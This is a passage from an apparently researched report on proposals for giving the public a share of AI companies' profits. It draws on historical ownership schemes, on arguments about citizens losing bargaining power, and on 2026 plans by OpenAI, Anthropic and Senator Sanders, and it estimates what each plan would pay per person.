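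Most people didn't know which companies were worth owning, and funds collected roughly two-thirds of the points. The best-known fund, Harvard Capital, had no connection with Harvard University and promised investors ten times their money. Banks in which the state still held large stakes ran many of the others. With weak rules and scattered shareholders, some managers moved companies' assets into their own firms, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling". A Czech court later tried Harvard Capital's founder, Viktor Kožený, in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

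Russia gave each citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles in 1992. Many people sold theirs at once because inflation was destroying their savings. Most companies also let their managers and workers buy 51% of the shares on favourable terms. Russia therefore briefly had employee ownership on an enormous scale, but managers bought out workers who needed cash or feared for their jobs.

The most famous fortunes came from a different programme, in which Russian banks lent money to the government in 1995 and took shares in large oil and metal companies as security. When the government didn't repay, the banks sold the shares in auctions they ran themselves, often to their own affiliates. The vouchers didn't cause those deals, but they had left Russians owning too little of the economy to lose much from them directly.

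Russia's experience supports the proposal by Growiec and his co-authors to ban the sale of universal basic capital. But a ban would not have helped the many people in the Czech Republic who kept their stakes and still lost the value because fund managers controlled the companies.

### Accounts for children

Britain's Child Trust Fund gave every child born between September 2002 and January 2011 a voucher worth at least £250 to save or invest until the age of 18. Children from poorer families received £500. If parents didn't use the voucher within a year, the tax authority, HMRC, opened an account for the child. The government paid in £2.0 billion, and about 6.3 million children got accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). Families or friends added money to only 37% of the accounts between 2005 and 2010.

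By April 2026, about 3.8 million child trust funds had matured, and 827,000, or 22%, were unclaimed. HMRC's *Almost 3 million young adults are ‘quids in’* puts their average value at £2,310. Many of the owners don't know they have an account. HMRC opened 28% of all accounts but 61% of the unclaimed ones, a figure that Which?'s *Over 750,000 child trust funds are unclaimed* takes from the Share Foundation, a charity. If HMRC also opened 28% of the accounts that have matured, almost half of its matured accounts are unclaimed, compared with about one in eight of those parents opened.

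Fees reduced the value of the accounts. Providers could charge up to 1.5% a year on the default type of account. At an annual return of 5% before fees, £250 grows to about £600 over 18 years without a charge and to about £465 with the maximum charge.

The United States began a similar scheme in 2025, called Trump Accounts. The government pays $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and other children can have an account without that payment. Relatives and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-cost index funds, and the child can't withdraw it until the year they turn 18.

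Few parents signed up for Trump Accounts. Tronco (2026), in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*, reports that 73.4 million children were eligible, but the Treasury had processed only about 5.6 million forms before it began opening accounts automatically in October 2026. By the end of November there were 70 million accounts, but parents had claimed only 8 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Much-Hyped Cash Giveaway Descends Into Chaos*. Automatic enrolment doesn't trigger the $1,000, which parents must request on a separate form. By early October the government had paid out $1.3 billion, enough for 1.3 million children, or about a fifth of those born since the start of 2025. Some families were still waiting for money they had requested.

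The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan added $250 to each of 25 million accounts, but more than 90% of those are unclaimed, according to CBS News' *Michael Dell says over 90% of Trump Accounts he helped fund*. SpaceX and its founder, Elon Musk, have promised every child two SpaceX shares, worth about $250 together. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, notes that SpaceX will create new shares for its half, so its existing shareholders bear the cost. Musk's half, about 1% of his holding, can't be given until June 2027.

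The SpaceX gift departs from the scheme's principle of spreading risk. Almazora (2026) explains in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* that families can't refuse donated shares and generally can't sell them for five years. The Treasury says in its regulations that such a holding rule attracts donors, who hope recipients will feel they have a stake in the company. The rule also spares the donor a rush of sales that would push down the share price. A child whose whole balance is $250 in SpaceX could lose most of it before anyone is allowed to sell.

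These accounts will probably widen differences in wealth between children. At 7% a year, the government's $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 a year, its child would have about $170,000 more. The $3,400 alone would yield roughly $135 a year at 4%, about an eighth of Alaska's dividend.

### Design choices and what they explain

| Scheme | Limit on sale | Who manages the assets | Spread of risk | Rule on spending |
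|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Residents can't sell | State corporation | Wide | About 5% of average value a year; legislators set the dividend |
| Norway | Residents can't sell | Arm of the central bank | Wide, all abroad | About 3% a year |
| 1MDB | Citizens couldn't sell | Company under the prime minister | A few large deals | None that worked |
| ESOPs | Until the employee leaves | Trustee | One company | None |
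| Czech vouchers | Weak | Loosely regulated private funds | Varied | None |
| Russian vouchers | None | Individuals, company managers | Often one company | None |
| Children's accounts | Until about 18 | Financial firms | Mostly wide; donated shares are an exception | None after 18 |

Limits on sale kept the Alaskan and Norwegian assets in public hands, but a similar limit on Malaysians' stake in 1MDB didn't save that fund. Independent management looks more important, since unchecked managers caused both 1MDB and the Czech funds to fail. Diversification would have helped United's staff. A spending rule preserves the assets for later, and Alaska's experience suggests that a limit on total spending is easier to keep than a formula for each person's payment. Alaska's legislators have largely respected the 2018 legal limit on the yearly transfer while ignoring the older dividend formula.

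The timing of payment also matters. Nearly 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people qualify for the dividend, although they have to apply every year. An application that brings $1,000 within months is worth filling in, whereas families can easily forget an account that a child can't touch until adulthood.

This comparison is weak evidence about what makes a scheme succeed. It covers seven schemes, chosen largely because they are well known, and they differ in many ways. Norway had an honest civil service before it had a fund, which may explain why the fund's managers are independent and why its money hasn't been stolen. Malaysia might have lost the money even with Norway's rules, because Najib had the power to change or ignore them. Russia issued its vouchers during an economic collapse that would have forced people to sell almost anything.

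These cases are also a limited guide for AI companies because of where their assets came from. Alaska and Norway saved income from oil that the state already controlled, and the Czech and Russian governments gave away companies they already owned. ESOPs buy shares from willing sellers, and the British and American governments funded children's accounts with public money. AI companies belong mostly to private investors, so a government would first have to acquire a stake in them.

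## Whether payments and shares would last once workers lose bargaining power

If a government acquired a large stake in AI companies, or promised everyone an income from their profits, people would depend on later governments and company managers to honour the arrangement. Today people can put pressure on both by striking, voting, protesting and refusing to cooperate. Some writers argue that AI would remove most of that pressure.

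### The argument in four steps

Drago and Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader version that also covers culture and law. In outline:

1. Governments and firms look after people partly because they need them. Educated workers pay more tax, soldiers defend the state, and companies have to pay well to keep skilled staff.
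2. AI systems and robots could do the work, AI companies' profits could supply the tax revenue, and machines could replace most soldiers and police officers.
3. Governments and firms would then lose little by neglecting people, who could no longer do much damage by refusing to cooperate.
4. Whoever held power could therefore cut promised payments, or dilute, tax or seize people's shares.

Suppose the public owns 30% of the invented software company at stage three, which entitles it to $6.75 million of the $22.5 million profit. If the company doubles the number of shares and gives all the new ones to its founders, this dilution cuts the public's stake to 15%, or about $3.4 million. A special 50% tax on the public's dividends would halve that again. Shareholders can normally challenge dilution in court, and voters can remove a government that tries such a tax, so the danger depends on whether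 courts and elections still work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't run without them. They think implicit influence matters more and is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For example, a government has to be careful how it treats the families its soldiers come from, and an officer can refuse to fire on a crowd.

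In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedy is political. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but fear that elections would decide less if AI systems drafted laws and AI companies paid for lobbying. The two groups disagree about whether law and habit can sustain democracy once the state no longer needs citizens for anything besides their votes.

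Whether payments and shares would last also depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled at stage two, the software company's 20 supervisors could still stop the business by walking out.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments need their people's taxes less than others because they rely largely on income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. According to Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse, oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would treat a similar dependence on taxes from AI companies as a warning sign.

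If the argument is right, oil money should make governments less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past rather than with other countries, since Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Countries that came to rely more on natural resources did not become more authoritarian, and some estimates suggested they became less so.

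Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800. They accept that the result may hold for the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced link between oil and autocracy from about 1980. In the 1970s, many governments had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to collect. Lall (2017) repeated the analysis after filling in missing data and also found the link only after those nationalisations. These results suggest that the danger comes from the state collecting the money, not from the oil itself.

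*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to 20 years after. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic, but that count is weak evidence because democracy was spreading in much of the world at the time. A better estimate, which allows for the general trend among these oil producers, is a relative gain of nine points after 15 years on a 100-point democracy scale. Saudi Arabia scored about 1 on this scale in the late 1970s, and Denmark scored 92 in the early 1990s.

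Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the decade after the peak, while protests grew and elections became more competitive. This fits the bargaining-power argument, but also the simpler explanation that rulers ran out of money to buy loyalty. A government rich in AI taxes would neither depend on its citizens for revenue nor run out of money to buy their loyalty.

Oil has done less damage to established democracies. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. *Oil discoveries and democracy* lists some studies that found oil made democracies more stable and others that found no such benefit. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The evidence that resource money keeps autocrats in power is therefore stronger than the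 evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

Autocracies with oil also differ in how they treat people. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that rulers in oil states provide generous welfare when they fear being overthrown. The Intelligence Curse quotes their comparison of Oman, whose ruler had faced a rebellion, and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

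Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people in an AI economy, because a ruler can later withdraw concessions, and AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless. The size of the payments may also matter. In a theoretical analysis, *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) find that sharing a large part of oil income can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it.

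Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where foreigners do most of the work, may be the closest parallels to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' labour. Citizens there have little say in politics but have received subsidies, public services and government jobs for decades. However, their rulers still rely on some of them as officials and soldiers. The foreign workers, whom the state can send home, receive far less.

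### How people won the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and could not credibly promise lasting payments. Payments made while crowds filled the streets could stop once the crowds went home, whereas the vote gave poorer people lasting influence over taxes and spending. A UBI would be similarly insecure if the people who granted it could later cancel it.

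The same theory implies that rulers who no longer feared revolution would have no reason to make concessions. But rulers have also made concessions for other reasons. In 1867 Britain's Conservative government roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 after a petition campaign, with no revolution in prospect. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* defends the role of fear but acknowledges that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform.

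States that needed mass armies also had reason to extend rights to the men who served in them. The Intelligence Curse gives a much older example, in which bronze was so scarce that only a small elite who fought from chariots could have bronze weapons. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Expensive autonomous weapons could reverse that change, though cheap drones that anyone could build might not.

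### Pensions and disability benefits

Pensions are the best evidence that states will support people they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every rich country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour employers don't value highly. They explain this partly by saying that each taxpayer pays because the others support a legal system that would punish a cheat, and the others support it because it would punish them if they stopped. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature preventing a similar arrangement from lasting indefinitely after AGI.

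Workers support pensions and disability benefits partly because they expect to grow old, could become disabled, and know that most pensioners paid into the system when they were young. A universal basic income in a largely automated economy might lack this support, since the owner of a robot company has little reason to expect to end up living on it. But its recipients would far outnumber today's pensioners. If 90% of voters lived on state payments, a party that promised to abolish the payments would be very unlikely to win an honest election.

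None of these cases involved an economy that could do without human labour. Oil states still needed officials, soldiers and foreign workers, and working taxpayers still fund pensions, so people might lose more power than these cases suggest. But the danger for democracies may be smaller than the cases suggest, because many oil states had weak institutions before they had oil money. The cases support the claim that payments can continue after recipients are no longer needed as workers, and that payments are safer where recipients also have political power. They can't show whether elections would remain honest if almost nobody worked.

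### How each arrangement could fail

UBI, public funds and individual shares are vulnerable in different ways.

| | A hostile government | A few companies dominate politics | Companies move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Can stop the next payment | They can lobby for lower taxes and a smaller payment | Tax revenue falls unless the state can tax their sales |
| Public fund | Can keep the dividends and use the votes itself | The fund can vote against managers, unless they secure non-voting shares | Dividends continue unless the new host country blocks them |
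| Individual shares | Has to take them from millions of owners | Scattered owners seldom vote together, so managers can ignore or dilute them | Dividends continue unless the new host country blocks them |

A UBI gives a hostile government the most direct hold over people, because it could threaten to stop a critic's payments. People who rely on the state to protect them from powerful companies become more vulnerable to the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. A public fund carries a similar risk, since the same government could control both the payments and the fund's shareholder votes.

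A government would find it harder to take millions of separate shareholdings quietly, but it could still do so. In 2008 Argentina's government took over the private pension accounts of millions of workers and moved them into the state system in return for a promise of state pensions, even though the country was a democracy that still needed its workers.

If companies move abroad, owning shares in them helps more than collecting taxes, but it also exposes people to a foreign government they can't vote out. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Companies may also gain concessions just by threatening to move. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxes AI heavily enough to pay for a UBI could fall behind its rivals. Data centres, power stations and mines are harder to move than profits, so a country that hosts them would have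 more bargaining power than one that only buys AI services. Hertz, who leads AI research at the UCL Policy Lab, asks who would fund incomes in the many countries without leading AI companies.

### Giving citizens an off switch

Trammell and Ho rank the "kill switch" version of universal basic capital highest for control. Under it, citizens could shut down, redirect or destroy the machines they own. A government might cancel people's shares, but it couldn't keep a factory running if its owners had switched it off. Trammell and Ho use the idea to illustrate what direct control would mean, and warn that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely risky.

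If a million citizens owned a power station and each had a switch that could shut it down, even one reckless owner in 100,000 would mean ten people ready to cause a blackout. Hackers and kidnappers would need only one owner's switch. If each switch instead controlled a millionth of the output, one person could do little harm. A strike by 300,000 owners would then cut the power supply by 30%, but it might also cut the supply to hospitals.

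Even a well-designed switch would work only while owners could reach it. A government with automated police could order whoever installs and maintains the switches to disconnect them. A strike today is harder to prevent in this way because workers withhold their own effort.

### The state as both shareholder and regulator

Public ownership could also lead a government to protect AI companies from competition and safety rules. Suppose a fund owned 20% of an AI developer worth $1 trillion. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the fund $20 billion, and citizens expecting dividends might object. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, argues that such a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The US government has already taken large stakes in the chip makers Intel and GlobalFoundries.

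The conflict already exists, because the 21% federal tax on company profits gives the US government a financial interest in those profits, much like a 21% holding without votes. A fund with a 20% stake would roughly double that interest and make the losses easier to see.

Spreading the fund's investments would weaken the conflict. If a cheap rival model cost one AI developer $10 billion in profit but saved other companies $10 billion, a fund that owned the same percentage of each company would lose nothing. A fund that also owned banks and hospitals would lose money when unsafe AI harmed them. Assigning ownership and regulation to separate agencies can also help. Norway's state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but a different authority supervises offshore safety. However, small, passive holdings give citizens little say over the companies.

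In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine worry more about a government taking over AI development, because one authority would then control both the technology and most of what the economy produces. They compare this with the Soviet Union, where supposedly temporary central power became Stalin's. They accept a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies, provided it must pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens, and they suggest constitutional guarantees of basic needs. A constitutional rule would probably be stronger than an ordinary law. Alaska's dividend formula was set by ordinary law, and legislators abandoned it.

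### Access to AI tools as well as income

Even with a comfortable income, a person might be unable to start a business, challenge an official decision or organise a campaign if a few companies controlled the AI systems needed for these activities. Hertz objects that proposals for a generous state income leave the chips, models and platforms with a wealthy few. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a "universal basic provision", which would treat access to powerful AI almost as an entitlement.

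Price is one barrier to individuals having capable AI of their own. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year. An employer would pay that to replace a worker, but few individuals could afford it. They want cheap open-weight models, local computing power, and tools that small businesses can train on their own knowledge and data. They hope each person will eventually have AI agents that earn money for them and depend on their judgement.

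Access to an AI agent might not earn people much by itself. If everyone had the same agent, competition would push down the price of its work, and most of the income would go to the owners of scarce things such as land and energy. Access could still help people who earned nothing from it, for example by letting them check which companies had lobbied for a law. Their access would be more secure if they owned the hardware, since a company can close an account as easily as a government can stop a payment.

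Wide access also lets more people misuse powerful AI. Drago and Laine propose improving defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing insecure software, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. Those defences would have to be in place before the dangerous capabilities arrived.

The rest of their plan also depends on people remaining useful long enough to acquire a stake in the AI economy. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected people to remain useful for at least a few years, because they thought AI systems would be slow to master vague tasks that depend on a lot of context. They want developers to prolong this period by building tools that work alongside people instead of autonomous agents, but they accept that it won't last forever.

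## Proposals for sharing AI profits and what they would pay

In 2026, AI company heads, a US senator and the president all suggested ways to give the public a stake in AI companies. Their plans differ in where the money would come from, who would hold the assets and whether anyone would have a right to payment.

### Altman's plans, from 2021 to 2026

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made an early proposal, the American Equity Fund, in an essay (Altman, 2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute cash and shares to every adult, and nobody could sell future payments or borrow against them.

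He estimated that this would pay about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults within a decade. He started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double, and took off 15% because the tax would lower prices. In trillions of dollars, that gives

(100 + 60) × 0.85 × 2.5% = 3.4 a year,

or $13,600 per adult. Land supplies $5,100 of this, so more than a third of the payment has nothing to do with AI companies.

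OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) is vaguer. It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that the paper doesn't specify how to finance the fund. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them.

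By July, there had been "very preliminary" conversations about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The aim was for other AI developers to give a similar stake. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, Altman had in mind something like Alaska's permanent fund, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

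Hill and Menke instead describe a trust whose payments would end once it had sold all its shares. They value a 5% stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of about $410 a year for each American.

### Sanders's bill

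In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory transfer ten times as large. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of the AI business alone.

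Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful. Each year the fund would send 5% of its value to the Treasury for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That assumes the Treasury spends all of it on cash rather than services, and that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. The six companies in Altman's plan are worth about $16 trillion, but that includes search advertising, office software and social networks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which other companies the bill would cover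 and how much of each counts as AI.

The payout would also reduce the fund's voting power. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, and a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had no co-sponsors. Even if it fails, the bill can draw attention to Sanders's campaign against the power of technology billionaires.

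### Anthropic's fund and Amodei's taxes

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company would commit 5% of its shares, and that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

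The formula is ambiguous about whether each 50% rise in Anthropic's value is measured from the previous rise or from the baseline. If the value rises tenfold from the baseline, the first reading gives five rises, and the fund could reach 15% of the shares. The second gives 18 rises, and the fund could reach 41%. The board could also add nothing to the fund.

The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* reports that the plan needed stockholders' approval and that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a nonprofit. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes Anthropic as mentioning gifts to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations", but no citizen would have a right to any of the money.

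In a June essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the key challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". In 2025 he had suggested a form of token tax, in which the government might take about 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace of about $68 billion a year, a 3% tax on the company would raise $2 billion, or $6 for each American.

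### Stakes that the US government already holds

The government has already been buying stakes in companies, separately from these plans. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whose analyst says the administration acted without approval from Congress. In the largest deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and got no seat on its board. When TIME asked President Trump about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

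It is undecided who would benefit from such stakes. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put the shares into Trump Accounts. Those accounts belong to children, so a 45-year-old who lost a job to AI would get nothing from them directly. Income from the existing stakes goes to the government with no set purpose, and a 2026 Fortune analysis found no rule directing it to people harmed by AI.

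### What each plan would pay per person

The table assumes 342 million Americans and a yearly payout of 4%, which lies between Norway's guideline of 3% and Alaska's 5%.

| Assets | Value | Per American | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% pledge, at the price of its public offering | $55 billion | $160 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at a $1.4 trillion valuation | $70 billion | $205 | $8 |
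| 5% of six leading companies (Altman) | $800 billion | $2,340 | $94 |
| 50% of AI businesses (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| All the shares of the six companies | $16 trillion | $46,800 | $1,870 |
| Fund that could pay a UBI of $12,000 | $103 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Even if the public owned the six companies outright, the companies would cover less than a sixth of a $12,000 UBI. At today's valuations, none of the 2026 plans could replace wages.

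The economist Kaushik Basu has argued for a universal basic share, which would give every citizen a claim on part of a country's total profits. If American companies made $4 trillion in profit a year and citizens received 10% of it, each would get about $1,170. That is more than Sanders's fund would pay, because the plan would cover more companies' profits, even though citizens would hold a much smaller fraction of each company.

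The choice of which companies to include matters because most largely automated firms won't be AI developers. The invented software company has sales of $40 million, far below Sanders's threshold, and it isn't on Altman's list of six. At stage three, a public stake in its AI suppliers would give citizens a claim on whatever profit the suppliers made from the $7 million the company pays them, but not on the company's own profit of $22.5 million. OpenAI's April paper does better on this point because its fund would also invest in firms that use AI.

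### If AI companies grow faster

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March 2026 and reports that it was later seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 64% more. That increase alone would raise the yearly payment of $94 by only about $3, because OpenAI is a small part of the six companies' total value. The payment would rise much more only if the whole group kept growing fast.

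The next table shows yearly payments per person, before inflation, if the fund pays out 4% every year by selling shares.

| Yearly rise in share prices | 5% stake, after ten years | 50% stake, after ten years | Years until the 50% stake pays $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $161 | $1,410 | 50 |
| 20% | $385 | $3,370 | 19 |
| 30% | $858 | $7,500 | 13 |
| 50% | $3,590 | $31,400 | 8 |

If their value grew 30% a year, the six companies would be worth about $220 trillion after ten years. A 5% return on that value would require profits of $11 trillion a year, about a third of America's current GDP. At 50% growth, the same return would require $46 trillion a year, more than America's entire current GDP. The last two rows are possible only if AI makes the whole economy much larger, as in the more extreme growth models. In that case, a 50% stake could pay for a UBI fairly soon, while a 5% stake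 would take more than 20 years to do so at 30% growth.

### Who would bear the cost

Critics point out that AI shares could crash. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If prices halved, a payment of $1,020 would become $510, and people who relied on it would want the government to make up the difference. Zuckerman doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have found a way to make lasting profits. If he is right, a fund limited to AI companies could lose heavily.

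The transfer also takes value from existing owners, some of whom are ordinary savers. Seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. If half of those seven companies' value counts as AI, Sanders's tax would cost someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index about $8,300, which would take roughly eight years of payments to recover. A person without shares would gain from the first payment.

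Most households are closer to the second case. If Americans owned all the taxed shares, in the same proportions as they own shares generally, the poorest half of households would give up about $77 billion of the $7 trillion and receive roughly half of the fund's benefits. These figures leave out pension rights.

The objection about investment is stronger. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but it would apply to every new company that reached $200 million in AI sales, so for a start-up it would work like a permanent rule. Suppose investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a start-up that has one chance in ten of being worth $2 billion and is otherwise worthless. On average they get back $20 million. If the government takes half of the successful company, that average falls to the $10 million they put in, so they would do better to invest elsewhere. A company with $199 million in AI sales would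 also have a reason to stop growing.

A single 5% transfer would cost the same investors $1 million of their expected $20 million. In his essay, Altman proposed starting with lower rates and reaching 2.5% a year only after the economy had grown by half. He also argued that the tax must stay well below companies' average growth rate.

Some analysts expect Sanders's tax to drive companies abroad, The Center Square reports. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters but kept either its US management or most of its shareholders. It would not stop founders from starting new companies abroad. In 2021, Altman proposed a tax based partly on how much of a company's revenue came from America, which would cover foreign companies too.

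### Whether companies are buying goodwill

Tech Policy Press calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) similarly argues that gifts such as Anthropic's fund and Elon Musk's promise of shares for children distract from the lack of regulation. Musk made his promise a day after Anthropic's announcement and advised giving "the shares directly to the public", so the two companies were also competing for credit.

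Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), written for large investors, argues that a public stake could make OpenAI harder to attack and harder to tax punitively. If OpenAI gave away a 5% stake and its value then rose by more than 5.3%, its other shareholders would be richer than before.

OpenAI's offer is also much smaller than the tax its chief executive proposed in 2021. That tax would have taken almost as much from the six companies in two years as the 5% plan would take once, and it would have continued every year.

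These motives don't make the shares worth less to the people who receive them, but they are a good reason to prefer a binding transfer to a promise. Anthropic controls its fund and can decide how much to add, whereas a company could not take back shares it had given to an independent public fund.

### Countries without leading AI companies

Sanders justifies public ownership by saying that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his fund would pay only Americans. Dividing $7 trillion among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would give each a share of about $850, and a 5% payout would be about $43 a year. That would matter to someone living on $3 a day. American politicians have little reason to propose sharing the fund globally, since doing so would cut the payment to voters by 96%.

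The United Arab Emirates, like Singapore, can buy its own stake. Its funds have discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI, Asianet Newsable reports. For countries with less money, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help private companies create value.

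Britain can bargain with AI companies because data centres need electricity and planning permission. Byrne writes that 315 more data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July, though some applications may be speculative. He says Microsoft was offered grid dates of 2033. A government could ask for shares in return for an earlier connection, but the company might build in another country instead. A poor country with an unreliable grid would have much less to offer. Byrne's aim is partly to make voters accept AI faster, because he thinks Britain needs the productivity gains.

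### What polls show

Nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI companies to share their wealth (Diamant 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). That is weak evidence of support for any particular plan, since a 5% gift and a 50% tax would both fit the description.

Mother Jones cites an AP-NORC survey in which about 80% of Americans said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to prioritise protecting jobs from AI. These respondents may want limits on automation or help with retraining rather than dividends.

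A King's College London poll that Byrne cites suggests why sharing AI profits appeals to people in Britain. In it, 65% expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly. These answers are predictions, so they don't show whether the same people would accept a public fund.

A more useful question would include what people would gain and lose financially. Researchers could ask people whether they would support a 50% tax on AI companies' shares if it paid them about $1,000 a year but reduced the value of pension funds. Support might fall among people with large pensions. It could also fall among people without pensions if they learned that the 5% plan would pay them $94.
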